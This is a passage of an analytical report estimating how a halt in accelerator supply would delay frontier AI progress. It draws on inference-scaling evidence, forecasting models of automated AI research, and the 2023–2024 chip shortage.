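The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the top two benchmarks differed widely between models. The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so the table provides little evidence about agents that start with small ones. HealthBench is the clearest case of larger budgets helping little, as a roughly 600-fold increase made almost no difference.

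McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, which overstates the models' practical performance because a user might not know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it was not.

Cyber tasks show a much larger effect. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. However, each improvement takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's earlier cyber tests, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

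The evidence is weaker for work that calls for judgement, including much of AI research. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose and run experiments, much longer reasoning only slightly improved Claude Opus 5.0's average performance. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate with more reasoning, but the highest setting brought no further improvement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

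Costs can also rise much faster than scores. On a set of AI research and engineering tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to compute. Still, a company short of chips would have good reason to accept the slightly lower score.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* finds a similar pattern within one model. His figures imply that GPT-5 needed a budget of about $10 for 45-minute tasks and $240 for two-hour tasks, a 24-fold increase in cost for tasks less than three times as long. Ord suspects that the prices behind these figures were too high, but lowering them would reduce both amounts by the same proportion.

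### Better answers or more of them

On a fixed installed base, every increase in compute per answer reduces the number of answers, unless the models become more efficient:

*answers per day = tokens the chips can process per day ÷ tokens per answer*

Suppose a company's chips can process a trillion tokens a day and an average answer takes 10,000. The company can give 100 million answers a day. If each answer takes ten times as much compute, it can give only 10 million. A threefold gain in efficiency would raise that to 30 million, but the company would need a tenfold gain to serve as many users as before.

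The company could instead give extra compute to only a few requests. If a share *p* of requests gets *m* times the usual compute, the number of answers falls to 1 ÷ (1 + *p*(*m* − 1)) of its old level.

| Share of requests given more compute | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% of the old number of answers | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| All | 10% | 1% |

A company could give 1% of its requests ten times the compute and still serve 92% as many requests as before. It might reserve the extra compute for its own research or for customers who pay far more. The best results AI could produce would then keep improving, while ordinary users would notice little change or slightly worse service.

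Long tasks would use up the spare compute quickly. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week of it. If each week-long task took a billion tokens, the company in the example could complete only 1,000 of them a day with all its chips. The real number would be somewhat higher, since many of those tokens are text the agent reads, which takes less compute to process than text it writes. A shortage would therefore limit how widely AI agents could be used much sooner than it limited what a single agent could do.

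### Gains that need few extra chips

Some post-training improvements come from better methods rather than larger runs. In one of Khatri's experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling on problems solved from 52% to 61%. The change made less difference in their final method, which already included other improvements. Removing problems that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. Epoch thinks that better and more varied tasks account for much of the progress in RL since o3. People can write such tasks without more accelerators, though testing them takes some compute.

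Other advances need little extra training compute but much more compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o on hard science and maths questions without much more training compute. For early reasoning models in general, Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to training costs, but that most of the improvement came from reasoning for about 30 times as long. Companies could supply the extra inference compute while data centres were expanding. In a chip freeze, they would have to take it from their existing chips every time a customer asked a hard question.

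Distillation, by contrast, reduces the compute per answer by training a smaller model on a large model's solutions until it gives similar answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from solutions written by o3-mini. Its RL stage then took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, although that excludes the compute used to create o3-mini. If a company could move half its requests to a model that needed a fifth of the compute, it would free 40% of its inference chips.

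Distillation mostly spreads existing capabilities rather than creating new ones, so it would advance frontier AI only if a company used the chips it freed for research or longer reasoning. Epoch warns that distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that a model below some size probably cannot be a good general agent.

Models can also learn to use fewer tokens. Epoch reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

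Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that comes from better chips, which would stop arriving in a shortage. Under Epoch's earlier assumption that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, the remaining efficiency gains would be about 3.7- to 7.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would offset a tenfold rise in compute per answer within 14 to 21 months. But if a lack of experiment compute slowed these gains as in the frozen-compute formula, with β between 0.5 and 1, offsetting that rise would take roughly two to seven years.

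### Months or years?

Moving more compute into RL and longer reasoning would probably sustain rapid progress for about a year. AISI previously estimated that the horizon on its cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. Using 20 times more tokens raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, which equals about 13 months of progress at that rate. Some of this gain is already in use, because many customers and researchers run agents with large token budgets. The gain would also be much smaller for tasks whose results are hard to check.

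A final large RL run might add several months of progress. If Ord is right that a tenfold increase in RL gives the same gain as tripling the amount of reasoning, such a run would roughly double the horizon on AISI's tasks, which equals about five months of progress. A company that had already used equal compute for RL and pretraining could continue from its existing model and skip pretraining, but the extra RL would still take about 4.5 times as much compute as its whole previous training run. One company could probably do that once, but it would use the same spare chips that could otherwise extend pretraining, so these months cannot simply be added to the extra year or so that larger training runs might provide.

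Improvements in tasks, data and distillation could continue for years, but probably more slowly. They would depend on the same limited supply of experiments as other algorithmic progress. If a developer had cut service to its customers to free up compute for longer reasoning, it would also have to use some of each efficiency gain to restore that service.

The most useful evidence would be a series of models built from one base model over a year or more, with both RL compute and tokens per answer held constant. If their capabilities kept rising quickly, better methods alone could sustain progress through a long shortage. Developers could also publish RL curves from their largest runs, which would show whether gains are levelling off. Tests of research judgement would also help, because a model that improves only on checkable tasks would be less useful to its developer in finding better algorithms.

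## How long a delay do forecasting models predict?

Larger training runs, better algorithms and longer reasoning would all reduce the effect of a chip shortage, but separate estimates of each don't show when AI would reach a given milestone. Forecasting models combine compute and research progress, so a forecaster can change the supply of compute and see how much later AI reaches the milestone. In one such model, a complete stop in compute growth causes a delay of either one year or nine, depending on when the stop begins. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development without extra chips, and evidence from late 2026 has changed many of their minds.

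### Time horizons tied to compute

Whitfill and colleagues, whose equation for research progress gave the frozen-compute results above, also used it to forecast METR's time horizon. Their model links the horizon to compute in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Raising effective compute by 1% raises the horizon by a certain percentage, which economists call an elasticity.
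2. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of training compute plus the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.
3. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

If developers always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total. Combining the steps then gives:

*growth rate of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute*

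The growth rates of compute and the horizon are proportional only if the elasticity stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because, between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, both can happen only if the elasticity was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

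Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of compute. For Llama, they measured horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they estimated horizons from benchmark scores.

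With a constant elasticity, each family should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level (an R² of 0.906). The lines flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, so the balance between model size and data changed as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains.

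The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with slower compute growth it would do so in 2033. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the elasticity also falls as models grow, as the flattening suggests it might, AI would reach 50% reliability even on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

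These delays all come from a gradual slowdown in spending, not a chip supply shock. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicted that compute growth would slow. For anyone who accepts such a slowdown, the baseline for measuring a shock's delay is 2033, not 2029.

The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because experiment compute is its only research input and better AI researchers therefore cannot speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that counts human researchers as an input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This test does not cover AI labour, which could grow much faster than staff numbers.

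The formula implies that the horizon stops growing as soon as compute does. That is too pessimistic for the first few years, because algorithmic progress would slow gradually. The elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, 0.454, allows a rough correction. If β is 1, algorithms become 4.8 times better in three years of frozen compute, which would about double the horizon. Making training runs five times larger on existing chips would double it again. The old trend would have produced the same fourfold gain in about 15 months, so a three-year freeze would delay progress by about 21 months.

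### An automated coder in 2030 or 2039

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In this model, better AI speeds up research, but a shortage of experiments can limit the gain. The coding milestone is called the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

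A run of the model from spring 2026 comes close to simulating a chip supply shock. In it, training and experiment compute both stop growing on a given date. The run uses parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, chose before that year's revisions.

| | Compute keeps growing | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated coder arrives** | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
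| **Time from the stop to the automated coder** | – | About 12 years instead of 3 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 |
| **Time from automated coder to superintelligence** | 1.3 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |

If compute growth stops in 2027, AI takes four times as long to reach the automated coder milestone. Roughly half of this slowdown comes from training. Larger training runs and better algorithms each contribute about half of AI progress, and stopping compute growth immediately removes the contribution of larger runs.

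Algorithmic progress then slows as well. The forecasters estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles or triples productivity. They expected experiment compute to grow two- to threefold a year and human labour 1.5- to twofold. At those rates, compute raises research productivity by 30 to 55% a year and labour by 10 to 20%, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth. Without compute growth, algorithmic progress would fall gradually towards 30% of its normal speed, averaging about half that speed over the first twelve years. Because algorithms normally account for half of overall progress and the other half would stop, overall progress would average about a quarter of its normal pace.

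This calculation leaves out automation, which could lengthen or shorten the predicted delay. AI systems that write code would replace some of the missing research effort. But in the full model, coding labour alone cannot make research more than 15 times as productive, because researchers run out of compute to test what the coders build.

### Why the date of the shock matters so much

Stopping compute growth in 2029 causes a delay of only about a year because the automated coder would be only 14 months away by then. Developers would have two more years of new chips, giving them at least four times as much compute as at the start of 2027. Algorithmic progress slows gradually, so it would still be close to its normal speed for much of those 14 months.

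Superintelligence would be delayed longer. After a 2029 freeze, the takeoff from automated coder to superintelligence would last four years instead of one and a third. Most of the total delay would therefore come after AI had fully automated coding, when developers already had very capable systems.

An informal simulation of military strikes on AI projects, which uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions about software, produced a similar pattern. Removing 90% of the leading company's present and future compute and attacking the chip supply chain delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The delay fell to six months when the strike came shortly before superintelligence would have finished training.

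The nine-year delay is an upper limit for a chip supply shock, even with Kokotajlo's older parameters, because compute growth in that run stops for good, while a real shortage would end. If the world needed three years to replace Taiwan's output and the chip industry then resumed where it had stopped, compute would be three years behind its old path, so the automated coder could arrive at most about three years late. The run also freezes training compute at once, although developers could probably keep enlarging their training runs for about a year by using more of their existing chips.

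The model's results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in its own. One of the 33 determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a bigger shift than the freeze causes. Comparing two runs with the same parameters does not remove this problem, because the parameter changes how far away the automated coder is, and the length of the delay depends on that distance.

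### Losing existing chips

Forecasters have also used a modified AI Futures Model to estimate how much longer AI progress would take if a company lost 90% of its research compute, with the same percentage cut to training, experiments and automated researchers. They estimate that it would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites a similar AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times faster.

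The sixfold figure compares a company that loses 90% of its compute with a baseline company that keeps its compute but gets no more. A developer cut off from new chips is in the baseline company's position, so the figure does not measure the effect of a chip supply shock. The estimate would fit a war that destroyed data centres, or a cloud provider giving most of a developer's accelerators to someone else.

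Progress slows sixfold instead of tenfold because the smaller company can partly replace hardware with better algorithms. Let *N* be the slowdown. To reach a given capability, the smaller company trains with a tenth of the hardware but for *N* times as long, so its algorithms have to be 10/*N* times better to make up the difference. Better algorithms are harder to improve, which slows research by a factor of (10/*N*)^β. Having fewer experiments slows it by another factor of 10^λ. Multiplying these two factors and solving for *N* gives:

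*N = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))*

If ten times as much experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as productive, λ is 0.4. The slowdown is then a factor of about 4 if β is 0.5, 5 if β is 1 and 6.3 if β is 2. If ideas never became harder to find, it would be 2.5. In the simulations, most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms are improving now. λ is also uncertain because it comes from a poll of AI researchers.

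The modified model corrects a problem that matters for any sudden loss of compute. Several older models multiply all the compute a developer has ever used for training by the quality of today's algorithms. They therefore treat a new algorithm as if it had also improved past training runs, and they predict that a company that lost nine-tenths of its compute would see its progress slow by only about half or less. The modified model applies a new algorithm only to training done after its discovery. It still treats all training as one continuous run, so it may understate the slowdown if developers have to restart training to use a new design.

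The formula behind the sixfold estimate can show how a shock would affect a later takeoff, though the estimate does not describe a shock directly. Suppose takeoff is too short for the stock of chips to grow much, so its speed depends on how much compute developers have when it begins. If factories closed one year before takeoff would have started, and the stock would otherwise have tripled in that year, developers would begin with a third of the compute. Scaled to that threefold loss, the estimate implies that takeoff would take about 2.3 times as long. If the factories closed two years before, developers would begin with a ninth of the compute, and takeoff would take more than five times as long.

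### Delays from deliberate measures

The AI Futures Project has used its models to estimate the effect of several deliberate slowdowns. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and of two lengths of waiting period, the set time a developer has to wait before using a new model for AI research. Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of their cap on research compute. The table lists these estimates alongside the spring run.

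| Measure or event | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
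| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |
| No compute growth from the start of 2029 | Automated coder | About 1 year |
| No compute growth from the start of 2027 | Automated coder | About 9 years |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different milestones, and the last two come from the spring, before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and the longer waiting period assumes, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model.

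Delaying pretraining has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments during the six weeks, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay. A six-week chip supply shock would probably cause even less delay, since it would not stop any training.

Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate roughly agrees with the formula for losing chips. Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute would leave a company that had been using 64% with about a quarter of its previous research compute, which would slow progress about threefold. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken six months would then take a year and a half.

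A 15% cap would also take effect on the first day, whereas a shock would need more than a year to leave developers equally short of compute. If dangerous capabilities are less than a year away, the cap would delay them more than losing every new chip would.

### Horizons that double twice as fast

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The seven-month doubling that Whitfill and colleagues used equals 3.3-fold growth a year. If the horizon's growth were proportional to compute growth, growth in training compute would have had to rise from about fivefold a year to more than twentyfold, but Epoch AI's data show no increase close to that size.

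The predicted date for month-long tasks now looks much too late. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so models need fewer than three more doublings to reach it. At the current pace, they would do so around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's spending was due to begin.

The faster trend does not seem to be a statistical accident. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could affect the doubling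 time, but this has not been tested.

However, some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a model's horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model improving much. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this effect cannot explain the fast growth in horizons since then.

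The cause of the acceleration matters more for a chip supply shock, and one candidate is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability began rising faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. *METR Time Horizons*, which had already put growth at about tenfold a year, predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. In that case, the acceleration would be temporary, the link between compute and time horizons would return, and a shock would slow progress roughly as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

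The other possible cause is AI's own contribution to research, which the model leaves out. If this is the main cause, progress depends less on new chips than it does in the model.

### How much can AI labour replace new chips?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff looked at internal data and estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several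 plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They have looked for the cause of the error but have not reached a firm conclusion.

The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts twice that year. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and partly because Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for an automated coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) largely replaced time horizons with a measure of how much AI speeds up software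 engineers, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need.

The November change was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Once that milestone is reached, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Running the AI Futures Model only with parameters that produce the 1.7-fold acceleration gives a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

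Besides bringing the milestone closer, these results weaken the nine-year estimate in a second way. The spring calculation assumed that labour contributed about 15% a year to the growth of research productivity, compared with about 40% from experiment compute. If labour, including AI, now also contributes 40%, compute accounts for half of the growth instead of 70%. A freeze would then slow algorithmic progress towards half its normal speed, instead of towards 30%. The loss would be larger if AI labour also stopped growing for lack of chips.

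Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He argues that extra labour could not have made research about twice as fast if experiments already tightly limited it, which rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. But he finds it plausible that compute will become the limit somewhat later, or that many algorithms will keep depending on larger training runs. So he thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for automated research, but only moderately supports a later acceleration on fixed compute.

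Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck is yet visible. That finding is weak evidence about the effects of a shock, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly in 2026, and a company with plenty of new chips would not yet have reached the limit that a shortage would impose.

### What if factories closed in early 2027?

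If Lifland and colleagues are right, a shock in January 2027 would delay the automation of AI research only slightly. Accelerators already in transit would keep arriving for months, and most of the compute needed for the next few models would be in place. Even in the spring run, a freeze that began 14 months before the automated coder delayed that milestone by only a year. With the milestone less than a year away, a January 2027 shock would probably delay it by a few months at most. A long shortage would matter more afterwards, when it could slow the takeoff.

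Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much further from this milestone. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

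A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Closing it would take a year and a half if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, and about three years if they doubled every seven months. Full automation of AI research would then arrive between mid-2028 and late 2030. A shortage that began in early 2027 would start early enough to reduce both training and experiments before then, and could delay automation by one to three years if the shortage lasted that long.

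The measured acceleration makes the short delay somewhat more likely for automated research, although OpenAI's figures for its own work give serious reason to doubt this. For superintelligence, a delay of a year or more is plausible on either view if the shortage lasts several years. That delay would be much shorter if AI research could keep accelerating on installed chips, but none of the evidence from 2026 tests whether it could.

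## Did the accelerator shortage of 2023 and 2024 slow frontier AI?

Forecasters have to assume how AI companies would respond to a lack of chips. The accelerator shortage of 2023 and 2024 offers some evidence, because for about a year these companies could not buy all the chips they wanted. The shortage delayed some products and may have delayed the largest training runs by a few months, but the best models do not seem to have improved more slowly because of it.

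### What ran short

Demand for accelerators jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Cloud providers struggled to find enough Nvidia H100s in early 2023, and the shortage then spread to AI companies of all sizes, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*. In May, Nvidia (2023) announced that it was "significantly increasing" supply.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the company could make enough processors but did not have enough capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Wei planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year.

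Wei forecast on the same call that TSMC's revenue would fall by about 10% in 2023, because customers were buying fewer chips for almost everything except AI. AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of revenue, so TSMC had spare fab capacity while its AI customers waited for chips.

In September, TSMC's chair, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of customer demand for CoWoS packaging and would need a year and a half to catch up. Orders had tripled, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI GPU Shortage Could Last Till 2025 Due To Supply Constraints*.

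High-bandwidth memory was the other scarce component. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware behind AI video, reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Chipmakers could therefore still switch wafers from other products to accelerators, but they had almost no spare packaging or memory.

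### How long buyers waited

The table sets Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment, beside reports of how hard its chips were to get.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Conditions for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $3.6 billion | Demand rising after ChatGPT's release |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | Cloud providers running short |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | TSMC unable to package enough chips |
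| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | Waits of 36 to 52 weeks for H100 servers |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | Waits of about 40 weeks at Dell in Taiwan in late 2023 |
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | Waits of 8 to 12 weeks at Dell in Taiwan |

Most of the revenue figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. The April 2023 figure is from MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the July figure is the year's total minus the other three quarters. The research firm Omdia estimated the longest waits, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, and TrendForce reported Dell's waits.

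The supply of AI computing power grew faster during the worst of the shortage than it did afterwards. Epoch AI finds that the computing power the industry added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Nvidia's sales grew about fivefold in the year when its chips were hardest to get, and in the quarter to January 2024 alone it sold more data-centre hardware than in the whole year to January 2023. Higher prices explain little of this sales growth, since Epoch finds that the performance a dollar could buy hardly changed until mid-2024.

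Delivery times improved sooner than TSMC had expected. Dell began receiving noticeably more GPUs from its suppliers in February 2024. That month, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reported that some companies with large stocks of H100s had begun to resell them. But Nvidia told investors at the same time that it expected its next generation of chips to be in short supply, according to a transcript from Rev (2024). By the spring of 2024, an ordinary business could get an H100 server within three months, while the leading AI developers still wanted more chips than they could get.

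### Late products

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would be happy if people used its products less. Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop and met Altman that month, reported that the shortage was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. These included wider access to a version of GPT-4 that could read longer documents, and a service that let customers adapt OpenAI's models to their own data. In both cases OpenAI had already trained the underlying models but lacked the chips to expand what it offered customers.

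The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 followed the same pattern. According to TechSpot (2025), OpenAI had planned to give it to two groups of paying subscribers at once but had enough chips only for those paying $200 a month, so the others had to wait until the following week. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* quotes Altman's estimate that wider access would take tens of thousands more GPUs. The model was also unusually expensive to run. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers.

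These product delays are well documented, but they are weak evidence about the pace of research. A developer that put research first would let customers wait and keep its training runs on schedule, so its products could ship late without any delay to training.

### Did the largest training runs come late?

One way to look for a delay is to compare the compute used to train successive models. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but leaked figures suggest OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

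GPT-4.5 was among the first models to use roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. That multiple is a guess based on two clues in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had usually raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole number in a GPT model's name, which suggests about tenfold for a half step. Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

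| Models | Increase in training compute | Time between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | About 100 times | 33 months | About 5 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | About 10 times | 23 months | About 3.3 times |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | About 25 times | 28 months | About 4 times |

Growth in frontier training compute looks slower after GPT-4. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, so GPT-4.5 was about six months late, and Grok 4 was about four months late. But fivefold may be too high a standard, since an earlier Epoch AI study estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Against that trend, GPT-4.5 was four months late and Grok 4 was one month late.

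An error in the estimate for GPT-4 could easily account for gaps of this size. Grok 4 came out on schedule even by the fivefold standard if GPT-4 used half as much compute as the leaked figures imply, but nine months late if GPT-4 used twice as much. GPT-4 may also have been unusually large for its time, which would make later growth measured from it look slow. No run larger than Grok 4 has a public compute estimate, so a recovery would not show up in the data.

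### How much delay could the shortage explain?

By a rough calculation, a lack of chips is enough to explain why OpenAI did not train a model of GPT-4.5's size in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. An H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, so GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to roughly 8,300 H100s. A run ten times larger over the same period would need about 83,000, which was most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 but only a fifth of it at the end of 2024.

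But OpenAI would have been short of compute for such a run even in a normal market. Because of the shortage, it missed out only on the chips it would have received if suppliers had met every order. If TSMC met 80% of orders, full supply would have given AI companies 25% more new accelerators. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 25% increase takes about two months (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years).

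The true figure could be higher or lower. Liu's 80% described all of TSMC's packaging customers, and some may have over-ordered to secure a place in the queue. Others may have held back orders they knew TSMC could not fill. If OpenAI received only half the chips it would have bought, the delay would be six months. That seems too pessimistic, because OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft, which Omdia estimated was one of the two largest buyers of H100s, along with Meta.

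Data on the largest computing clusters also suggest that the effect was small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months and kept pace with the needs of the largest training runs. If the shortage had severely held back training, clusters should have fallen behind those needs.

### Did the models improve more slowly?

The most capable models were often not the largest, and the compute used to train them grew slowly after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times as much by the end of that period.

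Frontier models kept getting more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Progress therefore sped up about six months after H100 deliveries had returned to normal.

Despite that timing, the shortage probably had not been holding capabilities back. If a backlog of chips had caused the acceleration, the best new models would have used far more training compute than earlier ones, and they did not. The six-point trend is also a poor measure of the shortage's effect because it doesn't separate the shortage from the periods before and after it, so it could hide a small slowdown in 2023.

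### Other reasons for the missing giant models

If frontier training did slow after GPT-4, the shortage is only one possible cause. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, considers why no company had clearly trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, by late 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which would have been "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

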